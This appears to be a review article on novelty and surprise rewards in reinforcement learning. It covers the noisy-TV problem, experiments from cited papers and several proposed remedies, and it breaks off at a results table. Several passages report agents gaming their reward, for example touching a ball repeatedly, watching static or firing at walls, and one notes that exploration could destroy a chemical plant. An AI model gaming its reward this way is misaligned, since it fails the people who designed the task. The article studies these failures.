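# How rewards for novelty and surprise go wrong, and what it would take to bound them

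## What does it mean to reward a machine for novelty or surprise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a warehouse. After each action it receives an observation and a number, the reward, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Some agents also have a world model, a component that predicts what the environment will do next, given what the agent has just observed and done. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as one point per delivery. An intrinsic reward is instead computed by the agent itself, from its record of past observations or from the errors of its own world model. Designers add it so that the agent will seek out situations that are rare or hard to predict.

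The main reason to reward novelty or surprise is that task rewards are often sparse. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches a goal. In a maze with one point at the exit and nothing elsewhere, every route scores the same until the agent first gets out, so it has nothing to learn from. The simplest remedy is for the agent to occasionally take a random action instead of the one that looks best. But if the exit lies behind twenty junctions, each with one right turning and one dead end, random choices find it about once in a million attempts.

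A bonus for reaching new parts of the maze gives the agent a signal long before it has found the exit. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write the usual arrangement as a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The designer sets β, the weight of the intrinsic bonus relative to the task reward, and separately chooses how to calculate the bonus. Researchers have tried many candidates. Murphy sorts them into rewards for learning about the environment and rewards for reaching new goals or mastering new skills. The quantities below all belong to the first group, although several of them end up rewarding something other than learning.

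### Rarity, prediction error and surprise

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished novelty from surprise, as Wu (2015) recounts in *Computational Curiosity*. He held that a stimulus's novelty depends on how often and how recently the observer has encountered it, and on how closely it resembles earlier stimuli. Surprise requires an expectation that a stimulus then contradicts. A room that an agent enters for the first time is therefore novel even if it looks exactly as the agent's world model predicted. The thousandth toss of a coin is hardly novel, but its outcome is still unpredictable.

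The simplest formula for novelty counts visits. If N is the number of times the agent has been in a state, including the present visit, then

count bonus = 1/√N

which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. As written, this works only where states recur exactly. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so every N would equal 1 and everything would look equally new. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a way round this that Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2016, the pseudo-count. A predictor assigns a probability to each observation. After one more sighting that probability rises, and the size of the rise implies how many sightings the predictor has in effect already had: a large jump means few, a small one means many. The method has a price. In a space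 too large to visit in full, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, the verdict that something is novel depends entirely on the model that decides which observations count as alike.

Prediction error needs a world model. The model outputs a guess about the next observation, the environment delivers the real one, and the reward is the distance between them, for example

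prediction error = (observation − guess)²

In a 1991 paper on curiosity and boredom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded a controller whenever its world model's predictions did not match what happened. He explained the reasoning later that year. Because the model keeps learning, its errors in any one place will often shrink. The reward there then shrinks too, and the controller turns to situations that the model cannot yet predict.

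Surprise is the counterpart for a model that outputs probabilities instead of a single guess. If the model gave probability q to the thing that then happened,

surprise = −log₂ q

in units called bits. An event with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, an event with probability one eighth carries 3 bits, and a certainty carries none. The two measures are closely related. When the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, surprise equals squared prediction error apart from a scale and a constant, and Murphy treats rewards for one as rewards for the other.

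### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Entropy is the average surprise of a random source when the observer knows its probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. An observer with the wrong probabilities is more surprised than this on average, and the excess disappears as the observer learns. Murphy draws out what follows for an agent: as the world model approaches the truth, its average surprise falls to the entropy of the source and stops there. Where the entropy is above zero, the reward never runs out.

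Schmidhuber described the difficulty in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). He wrote that in a partly random environment, a controller rewarded for its model's prediction errors will concentrate on the parts that are "inherently unpredictable", because the model keeps making mistakes there even though it cannot be expected to improve. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, after a screen full of static.

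Behind it lies a distinction between two sources of unpredictability. Irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty is the part that no amount of data removes, as with a fair coin. Reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty comes from the observer's own ignorance and shrinks with data. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner, one that starts from correct odds and updates them by the rules of probability, the two simply add up:

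expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible entropy

Squared error can be split into a similar sum, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues take from the literature on choosing training data. The total is made up of noise in the environment, bias (the model's systematic error) and variance (how much the model's predictions vary with the particular data it saw). They argue that a curious agent should seek out variance, because more experience reduces it. But the agent observes only the total error, which can be large even when the variance is small.

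Information gain, the reducible part of surprise, can serve as a reward in its own right. Suppose the agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a probability. Write q(h) for the probability of hypothesis h before an observation and p(h) for its probability afterwards. Then

information gain = Σ p(h) log₂ [p(h)/q(h)]

a quantity that statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old. If an observation narrows eight equally likely hypotheses down to one, the gain is 3 bits. If it leaves the beliefs where they were, the gain is zero, however improbable the observation was. The formula is short but expensive to use, because the agent has to represent the hypotheses explicitly and recompute its beliefs over all of them. Elmoznino and colleagues note that in general no exact computation is feasible.

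Learning progress avoids the list of hypotheses by comparing the world model with its own earlier state:

learning progress = old error − new error

Both errors concern the same observation, once before the model has trained on it and once after. Schmidhuber made this repair himself in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. He added a second module that estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and he rewarded the controller for changes in that estimate, on top of any external reward. He tested the scheme in an artificial two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. The experiment showed that the principle could work, but random search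 is a weak baseline and 100 states is a very small world, so it didn't settle how well the scheme would work at scale.

Information gain and learning progress overlap but are not the same. Learning progress depends on which error the designer chooses to measure, and neither quantity usually accounts for how large the model has grown. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prefer a related measure that does, compression progress, which is the drop in the number of bits needed to describe the model plus all the data it has seen. They also object that all of these measures are known only after the system has learned, whereas an agent must choose where to go beforehand and so must predict its own progress.

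### A coin and a corridor

A small example shows how much these rewards can differ. An agent can visit a room or a corridor. Each visit to the room yields one toss of a coin that the agent knows is fair. The corridor has a fixed bend at the far end, either left or right, and the agent starts with even odds on each. Each walk down the corridor reveals the bend. Assume the agent is an ideal learner with a perfect memory. If the two possible outcomes in each place are coded as 0 and 1, the best guess under even odds is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25.

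| Reward | Coin, visit 1 | Coin, visit 10 | Coin, visit 100 | Corridor, visit 1 | Corridor, visit 10 | Corridor, visit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

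The first visit to either place brings 1 bit of surprise, so an agent that looks only at its surprise cannot tell them apart. The bit from the corridor is all information gain, while the bit from the coin is all irreducible entropy. The corridor brings no more surprise after the first visit, so a hundred walks bring 1 bit in total, while a hundred tosses bring 100 bits. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore stay with the coin. An agent that maximises prediction error will do the same, although prediction error is measured on a different scale.

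The count bonus fades at the same rate for the coin and the corridor because it depends only on the number of visits. A hundred visits to either place give a total bonus of about 18.6. On the tenth walk, the bonus is still 0.32, although the agent learned the whole map on the first. Only information gain and learning progress reward the agent once for the corridor and never for the coin.

The zeros in the table are for an ideal learner who knows the coin is fair. If the agent instead starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, it learns from the first toss. On average, about 0.28 of the 1 bit is information about the bias and 0.72 is irreducible. By the hundredth toss, the information about the bias has fallen to roughly 0.007 bits per toss. In the corridor, a neural network would not learn the bend from a single walk. Its surprise would fall over many visits, and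 its learning progress would be spread across them, still adding up to 1 bit as long as nothing else changes the network's forecast between visits.

### Generative models, reward hacking and safe exploration

Developers add similar terms when they train models that generate text. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show why: many of the standard training algorithms reduce a model's entropy as a side effect, so its attempts at a problem grow more and more alike. The conventional counterweight is an entropy bonus, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, write as

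training objective = task objective + β × entropy

Here the entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and added up over the whole answer. An entropy bonus depends on how unpredictable the model's output is, whereas a surprise reward depends on how unpredictable the environment is. The weight β is again hard to set. Hu and colleagues found that a small value hardly encourages exploration, while a large one can push the model towards giving every token the same probability. Other developers reward answers that differ from earlier ones, though *ExTra* (2026) does so only when the answer is correct.

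Any such term changes what the agent is optimising. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. In Murphy's example from simulated football, a designer adds a reward for touching the ball, and the agent may learn to touch and release it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This is called reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward as written but fails at what its designer wanted. The agent that stays with the coin is another case, if the designer wanted a map of the building. Its training worked correctly, since tossing the coin is the best policy for the reward it has.

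Safe exploration, which means learning by trial without causing unacceptable or irreversible harm, is a separate requirement. An agent can hack its reward harmlessly, as the coin-tosser does, and it can also do great damage while exploring exactly as its designer hoped. None of the formulas above has a term for harm. In a chemical plant, an agent could earn information gain without hacking its reward by opening every valve once to find out what it does, and one of those trials could destroy the plant.

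## Why does random noise hold a curious agent's attention?

A surprise-driven agent gets 1 bit of reward each time it tosses a fair coin. It gets far more from watching television static, which has thousands of flickering pixels, so an agent that maximises prediction error will tend to keep watching.

When the screen comes into view, the world model predicts the next frame. The pixels of static do not depend on the previous frame, so the prediction is badly wrong and the agent receives a large intrinsic reward. Its learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to the screen more likely. The agent comes back and the world model trains on the new frames, but nothing in them helps it to predict the next ones, so the error is as large on the thousandth visit as on the first. The errors in the rest of the maze shrink, because walls and doors stay where they are. As training goes on, the screen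 therefore gives more and more reward relative to the rest of the maze.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) builds a minimal version of the trap in a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each displaying 200 black or white pixels. A cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, while a cell in the right half shows a fresh random one on every visit. If black and white are coded as 0 and 1, the best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time. Over 200 pixels, the distance between guess and observation is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and training cannot lower it. An agent that received this distance as its reward spent 11.2% of its early steps in the learnable left half, and practically none after step 15,000 of 35,000. In the end, its world model predicted the learnable half about as badly as an untrained one. An agent that moved at random finished with a third of the error,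 although random movement does unusually well in a grid without walls.

### The television in the maze

The best-known test is older. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. With one of the two main designs, the agents collected more game points than a random player in about three quarters of the Atari games, even though the points were not part of their reward. The researchers did not see the noise trap in any of the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

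Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a 3D maze of nine rooms, starting it in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or stand still, and its only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal with this reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time when it also received a curiosity bonus. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent another action, which switched the channel at random.

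They tried this with two ways of summarising the images for the world model, since predicting raw pixels had worked badly in the games. Random features come from a neural network that is never trained and so keeps its random starting weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict, from two consecutive images, which action the agent took in between. Details that the agent cannot affect are of little help in this prediction, so the network should discard ordinary static. But the remote control makes this filtering less effective, because the network has to register what is on the screen to tell whether the agent has just switched the channel.

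The television "drastically" slowed learning with both kinds of features. Burda and colleagues show learning curves but give no single figure for the slowdown. They also report that some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training, so in those runs the television delayed learning for a long time but didn't prevent it. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the goal gives a reward again in every episode (one run from start to reset), so an agent that has stumbled on it often enough may come to prefer it.

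### The couch potato

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) calls this "couch-potato" behaviour. In its thought experiment, an agent searching a maze holds a remote control, and every press brings up a random image from a fixed set. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) adds that the presses stay surprising even after the agent has seen every image. With 32 equally likely images, for example, each press still carries 5 bits of surprise. The images are no longer novel by then, so the surprise comes entirely from their order.

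Savinov and colleagues then saw the same behaviour without adding a television. They were testing the intrinsic curiosity module, an established method that rewards prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, in mazes from DMLab, a 3D simulator. DMLab's standard actions include firing a gadget that marks the walls. In the mazes where goals were hardest to reach, the curious agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition.

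The researchers also removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. In these mazes, the curiosity bonus made the agent explore less than it would have with no reward. The curious agent scored 72, and the same learning algorithm with no reward scored 191. Taking away the fire action changed little, with the curious agent scoring 87 and the other 217. From the videos, Savinov and colleagues suspected that the curious agent was now staying near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole view. Each score is an average over 30 runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gaps.

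### Scene noise, triggered noise and learnable distractors

These cases differ in where the unpredictability comes from. Scene noise, such as static on a screen, continues whatever the agent does. If the noise is confined to one spot, the agent has to go there and keep looking to collect the bonus. Noise that fills the view everywhere adds about the same bonus to every action, so it favours none of them, but it can still obscure the smaller signal from an unexplored room.

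Triggered noise appears when the agent acts, as with the remote control. It should be the worse problem, because the agent can produce surprise on demand. The reward also comes right after one particular action, which is the easiest kind of connection for reinforcement learning to pick up. Inverse-dynamics features can filter out static that the agent has no influence on, but they don't filter out triggered noise.

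The one direct comparison does not show that noise the agent can trigger is worse than constant noise. Savinov and colleagues filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pixels, which changed either at every step or only when the agent took a special action. The curious agent's score fell from 23.8 to 7.7 with constant noise and to 7.6 with triggered noise. But the score of an agent without any curiosity bonus also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6 and 9.8, so much of the damage must have come from the flicker making the images harder to use. The noisy patch also moved with the agent, so there was no quiet part of the maze to compare it with. The argument that triggered noise is worse rests more on the mechanism than on these scores.

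Learnable distractors are deterministic but irrelevant to the task. The marks that firing leaves on DMLab walls are an example. Savinov and Lillicrap note that these marks are predictable in theory, but that predicting them apparently takes more physics than the agent has learned. A better world model would learn to predict them and the reward would fade, so the agent would have lost only time. For a weak world model, the marks have the same effect as random noise. More generally, Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a restricted view of the environment can trap an agent in the same way as real randomness.

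A predictable distractor can also mislead a reward for novelty. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, tested a search method that favours behaviours that produce images unlike earlier ones. In a task where a jointed arm pushes a ball, it covered fewer ball positions than a search given the ball's coordinates. Each new pose of the arm changes the image, even if the ball hasn't moved. Paolo suspects the arm caused the weaker result, because the method had done about as well as the other search in an earlier ball task where the images showed no arm.

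### Why counting visits does not help

Random noise can hold an agent's attention even when its bonus depends on counts rather than prediction. The bonus for watching a television with 32 fixed images soon shrinks, because the agent sees each image many times. But a screen of 200 random black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 60 zeros, so the agent will never see the same one twice. Every frame earns the full bonus of 1, while a corridor that the agent has walked a hundred times earns 0.1.

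Bhaskara and Wang's grid shows the effect with random network distillation, a widely used stand-in for counting visits. One network is trained to copy the outputs of another, fixed network, and the copying error serves as the bonus because it is large for unfamiliar inputs. When the input was the pixel pattern, the agent spent 1.3% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 52.8% when the input was the agent's position.

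Counting positions avoids the trap, but it doesn't direct the agent to what it can learn. An agent that kept an exact count of its visits to each cell spent 58.7% of its late steps in the learnable half, but its world model finished with more than twice the error of the random walker's. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this error to the time the agent spent on noisy cells, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the random walker spent even more of its late steps there.

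Count-based bonuses fail in another way when every observation is new, as it is for a robot with a camera. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that clocks, television images and trees moving outside the window are enough to make every image in a household unique. Such noise does not draw the agent to any particular place, but the bonus gives it no guidance either. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) reports the same weakness in a grid game with a locked door.

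Even a clock can defeat a novelty reward. Henaff and colleagues tested a leading count-based method in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games whose observations include a step counter. The counter made every observation in an episode unique, and the method failed completely. Counting only the agent's position solved one of two test tasks, and counting only the game's text messages solved the other. Both fixes required the designer to know in advance which part of the observation mattered.

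### Watching is the best policy for this reward

A small calculation with invented numbers suggests that a better training algorithm would not fix this. Watching the television earns the agent 3 points a step for as long as it watches. Exploring the maze earns 10 points a step at first, falling steadily to zero over 1,000 steps as the maze becomes familiar, for a total of 5,000 points. The exit is at the very end of the maze and gives 100 points, once.

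| Plan | Points in 10,000 steps | Points in 100,000 steps | Finds the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 5,100 | 5,100 | Yes |
| Watch only | 30,000 | 300,000 | No |
| Explore the whole maze, then watch | 32,100 | 302,100 | Yes |
| Explore for 700 steps, then watch | 32,450 | 302,450 | No |

The best plan is to explore the maze for the first 700 steps, while it yields more reward per step than the television, and then watch until the end. Spending the last 300 steps in the maze would earn 450 points, compared with 900 from watching, so finishing the maze would be worthwhile only if the exit were worth more than 450 points. Like the coin-tosser, an agent that follows this plan has learned its reward correctly, and a stronger learning algorithm would only find the plan sooner. A longer run would only add more time watching television. Making the agent more patient doesn't help either.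 Viteri and colleagues found that a surprise-driven agent still prefers a display it already knows to be random, even when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Lowering β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, doesn't help until the agent has found the exit. Before then, every reward it has received is intrinsic, so multiplying them all by the same smaller number means the television still earns more than the last rooms of the maze. Once the agent has found the exit, a lower β does help, because the exit then counts for more relative to the television.

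### The test in 2026

Researchers still cite the noisy television as a standard objection to surprise rewards, as in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026). They also use it to test new methods. For example, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) adds a noisy region to a 256 × 256 grid and reports that its agent still covered the whole grid.

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) makes the most systematic recent use of noise to test curious agents. Five of its twelve tasks contain triggered noise, where the agent controls when the noise changes but not what appears. In two grid games, the action for dropping an object, which has no use in the task, also repaints the visible floor in random colours. In a third, it recolours an orb. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, one component of the movement command recolours the walls. The researchers trained the agents without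 any task reward and measured how often the agents solved the grid games by accident, or how much of the environment they covered in the other tasks.

In the grid games, five of the seven methods dropped to almost no successes once the noise was available. They included random network distillation, the intrinsic curiosity module and the method that Henaff and colleagues had designed to replace simple counts. Without the noise, one of the five had achieved about twice as many successes on the hardest game as the next-best method.

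The noise did less harm in a puzzle where a robot arm presses nine buttons and the centre button also changes the robot's colours. Several methods kept most of their coverage there, and one improved, which Joseph and colleagues cannot explain. The effect may be milder because pressing the centre button also changes the state of the puzzle, so an agent that chases the colours still makes moves in the game. The two methods that kept succeeding in the grid games both reward disagreement among several world models rather than a single model's error.

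## Can an agent tell noise from something it could learn?

An agent cannot tell from a single prediction error whether it has met noise, such as a coin toss, or something it could learn, such as a new corridor. It needs more information, such as the action it just took, the predictions of other models or the size of its earlier errors. The fixes researchers have proposed differ mainly in which information they use. Each works as long as that information tracks what the agent can still learn, and fails otherwise.

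### Predicting only what the agent controls

The intrinsic curiosity module, the method behind the agent that fired at the walls until it ran out of ammunition, limits what the world model has to predict by using inverse-dynamics features. The network that produces them, the encoder, trains together with an inverse model that guesses the agent's last action from them. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. Joseph and colleagues write the reward as

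inverse-dynamics reward = ½ × (next features − predicted features)²

summed over the features. The features should leave out whatever the agent can't affect, such as leaves blowing outside a window, but a television with a remote control gets past this filter, as Burda and colleagues' maze showed.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. First, training gives the encoder no reason to keep the leaves, but it doesn't penalise keeping them either. Where the agent's actions have little effect, the inverse model has almost nothing to learn from, and noise can stay in the features. Second, the filter can remove useful information. If an agent steps off a ledge and sees a clue while falling, it has no control during the fall, so the encoder gets little signal to preserve the clue, even if it would be useful later.

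Ordinary movement can trap an agent in the same way, without a television. Blad and colleagues tested the module in MultiRoom, a grid game in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it and must cross a chain of rooms. Each turn brings new cells into view, and the forward model can't predict them from the previous view. The encoder keeps the visible layout because it makes turns easy to recognise. Turning therefore keeps earning reward, and in the six-room version the agent spent the great majority of its steps turning.

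Later encoders use several actions instead of one. Blad and colleagues note that these can provably separate what the agent influences from what it doesn't, although long action sequences make training harder. The reward is still the prediction error on the features that remain.

### Copying a fixed random network

Random network distillation removes the forecast altogether. Its reward is the error that one network, the predictor, makes in copying a fixed random one:

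copying error = (predictor's output − fixed network's output)²

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor can learn that output. The order of the images doesn't matter, because the predictor processes one image at a time. For a television with 32 pictures, the bonus should fade once the predictor has learned the fixed network's output for each picture.

This reasoning fails when the static never repeats, as in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. Le, Do and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Beyond Surprise*, using a 3D maze with a random layout. One of the agent's four actions replaced its view with a new image of white noise, so it could watch the television anywhere in the maze. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a red box. An agent with no curiosity bonus reached an average score of about 0.85, and neither random network distillation nor an ensemble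 of world models did better.

Le and colleagues' remedy is to reward the novelty of a surprise instead of its size. A second network receives the full pattern of the copying error and reconstructs it with the help of a memory of errors from earlier in the episode. The reward is the error in this reconstruction. The network can learn to pass patternless errors straight through, so static should produce little reward. Adding this method to random network distillation raised its score by around 25%, to about 0.9, which is only 0.05 more than the agent with no curiosity bonus, averaged over five runs. But a network that passes everything through would also reconstruct new and meaningful errors, so they would produce little reward too, and the formula doesn't rule this out.

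Blad and colleagues raise two objections unrelated to noise. First, because the fixed network is random, the way it measures similarity between images is arbitrary and may exaggerate differences that don't matter. Second, the bonus doesn't return once it has faded. If an agent reaches a region before it has the skills to learn from it, the predictor still learns to match the fixed network's outputs for the images there, so the reward for going back is gone by the time the agent has those skills.

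### Measuring disagreement among several models

The methods that kept succeeding in Joseph and colleagues' noisy grid games both use an ensemble, which here means five world models that train on the same experience from different random starting weights. The basic reward is

disagreement = variance of the models' predictions, averaged over the features

The real outcome does not appear in this formula. Models trained to minimise squared error on a fair coin all move towards predicting 0.5, so their predictions converge even though each is still wrong by 0.5 on every toss. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes the same effect, in which the variance between the models decays while the prediction error stays high. Models that have not been trained on the bend in the corridor will probably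 make different predictions, which converge once the models have learned it.

The models' guesses converge gradually. If each model estimated the coin's average from its own n tosses, the variance between their guesses would be about 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after 10 tosses and 0.0025 after 100. A new source of noise therefore produces a reward for disagreement that fades over time, whereas the squared error stays at 0.25.

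Joseph and colleagues call ensembles immune to such noise "by construction", which is hard to reconcile with the result in Le and colleagues' maze. One possible explanation is that the models must also predict what follows a random image, and their predictions can differ when none of them was trained on that input. Joseph and colleagues' models predict the compact internal state of a larger world model instead of raw images, which may reduce the problem. Neither experiment tested this.

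Models can also agree too soon. Disagreement measures only variance, not noise or bias, so it misses a mistake that all the models share. Furutanpey and Dustdar measured the variance across an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward and learn from shared targets. The variance had collapsed to about 0.0000001, far too little to guide exploration, and they used a count-based bonus instead.

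### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract the part that the agent should have expected. They call their agents aleatoric mapping agents, and took the idea from a theory about acetylcholine, a signalling chemical that may tell the brain how uncertain its own predictions are. The world model has two outputs for every component of the next observation: a guess, and a variance, which is the squared error that the model expects to make. The reward is

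noise-corrected error = (observation − guess)² − η × predicted variance

averaged over the components, where η is a weight that the designer sets. Both outputs train on one loss:

loss = ½ × (observation − guess)² / predicted variance + ½ × λ × log(predicted variance)

Raising the predicted variance shrinks the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the predicted variance settles at the average squared error. For a fair coin that is 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With λ = 2, the predicted variance would settle at 0.125, and the agent would keep getting a reward of 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 from the coin. The result therefore depends on both λ and η.

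This method can fail because a learnable error looks like noise until the model has learned it. If the variance output adapts faster than the prediction, the agent treats the corridor as noise before it has learned the bend. If it adapts more slowly, the agent keeps watching static until the variance output catches up.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the model on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the noise-corrected reward ended up about equal for both. They then placed agents in grids of four and six rooms with a television that the agent could trigger. Without the television, agents explored about equally well with either reward. With it, only agents using the corrected reward still explored much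 of the grid. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the work, adds that randomness set off by the agent can also trap agents using other common methods that researchers had thought immune.

Furutanpey and Dustdar go further and make noise unpleasant instead of neutral:

reward = information gain − w × irreducible entropy

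With a weight w of 0.5, the agent loses half a point on each toss of a coin it knows to be fair. It would therefore avoid a noisy room even if something useful lay behind it, so they withhold the penalty when the agent can expect enough new information in the next few steps. Their paper is mainly theoretical, with experiments in two 10 × 10 grids.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Another approach lets the model look at the outcome before it has to account for it. Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed this in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022). One network reads the outcome and produces a short code for whatever nobody could have foreseen. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the previous observation, the action and this code. The central part of the reward is

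hindsight error = (outcome − reconstruction)²

For a coin toss, the code can record "heads". The reconstruction is then perfect, so the agent gets no reward, even though the outcome was unpredictable.

The code could copy the entire outcome, and then the agent would earn no reward in the corridor either. To prevent this, a further training term pushes the code to be statistically independent of the previous observation and the action. The bend always follows from walking down that corridor, so an independent code cannot encode it, and the agent earns reward until its model has learned to predict the bend.

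The method depends on how well the training enforces this independence. If learnable facts leak into the code, the agent is no longer rewarded for learning them, and if the code is too small to hold the noise, the agent is still rewarded for encountering it. Jarrett and colleagues tried the method in a grid world with several kinds of randomness and in Atari games where the console sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. It outperformed the curiosity method it builds on, including in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for very sparse rewards.

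### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea of paying for improvement and adapt it to agents that see images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The agent repeats these steps:

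1. It takes an action, receives the next observation and computes the current error, which is the logarithm of the dynamics model's squared error averaged over all pixels.
2. It stores the transition in one memory. In a second memory of fixed size, it stores the observation, the action and the error.
3. It takes the error model's estimate of the earlier error and subtracts the current error. The difference is the intrinsic reward, which stays at zero until the second memory is full.
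4. It adds β times this reward to the task reward and updates its policy, using any reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Every N steps, both networks train on their memories. The stored errors come from the dynamics model as it was before this update, so the error model always lags behind it.

In short,

progress reward = expected earlier log error − current log error

For the coin, the squared error is 0.25 before and after an update, so the reward is zero. If an update cuts the error in the corridor from 0.25 to 0.01, the reward is the natural logarithm of 25, or about 3.2. The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio between the two errors, so cutting the error from 0.25 to 0.125 gives the same reward as cutting it from 0.002 to 0.001.

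Schmidhuber's simplest version of learning progress compares two errors on the same observation. Here, the agent instead compares its error on the latest observation with the average of its earlier errors in similar situations. With television static, some frames happen to be closer to the agent's guess than others, so it receives small positive and negative rewards that cancel out over time.

Hou and colleagues prove a link between this kind of reward and information gain:

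progress reward ≥ information gain / c

Here c is a positive constant, equal to n/2 for n observations with bell-curve noise. They also prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the reverse holds if models with different errors always differ in how well they fit the data. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality sets only a minimum for the reward, so a situation that offers less information can still earn a larger reward.

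The proof assumes that every observation equals the model's prediction plus independent bell-curve noise with the same spread everywhere. A television in one corner of a quiet maze violates this assumption, because the noise is large there and small elsewhere. So does a screen that jumps between photographs. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how far the theorem holds without the assumption, and they turn to experiments.

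The algorithm also differs from the theorem. Its error model averages the recorded errors of a single network, whereas the earlier error in the theorem is an average over all the models that the agent considered possible before seeing the data. A second theorem is meant to show that averaging is necessary, because a comparison with one earlier model can be negative even though the agent has gained information. But that can happen only if the earlier model fits the data better than the updated one, which is impossible if the updated model is the best possible fit, as Hou and colleagues recommend.

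### How well it worked with and without noise

On the handwritten digits, the progress reward fell to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's reward took about 400 steps to do the same, and until then it differed between the two kinds of pair.

Hou and colleagues tested pure exploration in MiniWorld, a 3D simulator, using a maze with three rooms and 2,176 positions the agent could visit. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Averaged over ten runs, their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, visited 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both cases. Without noise, the best method rewarded distance from earlier observations in the episode and visited 1,276. Learning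 Progress Monitoring's average of 1,347.6 across the three versions implies that it visited about 1,269 without noise, nearly as many. It seems to have explored more with noise than without it. Nothing in its design explains why, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

The second test was MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each method reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

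| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
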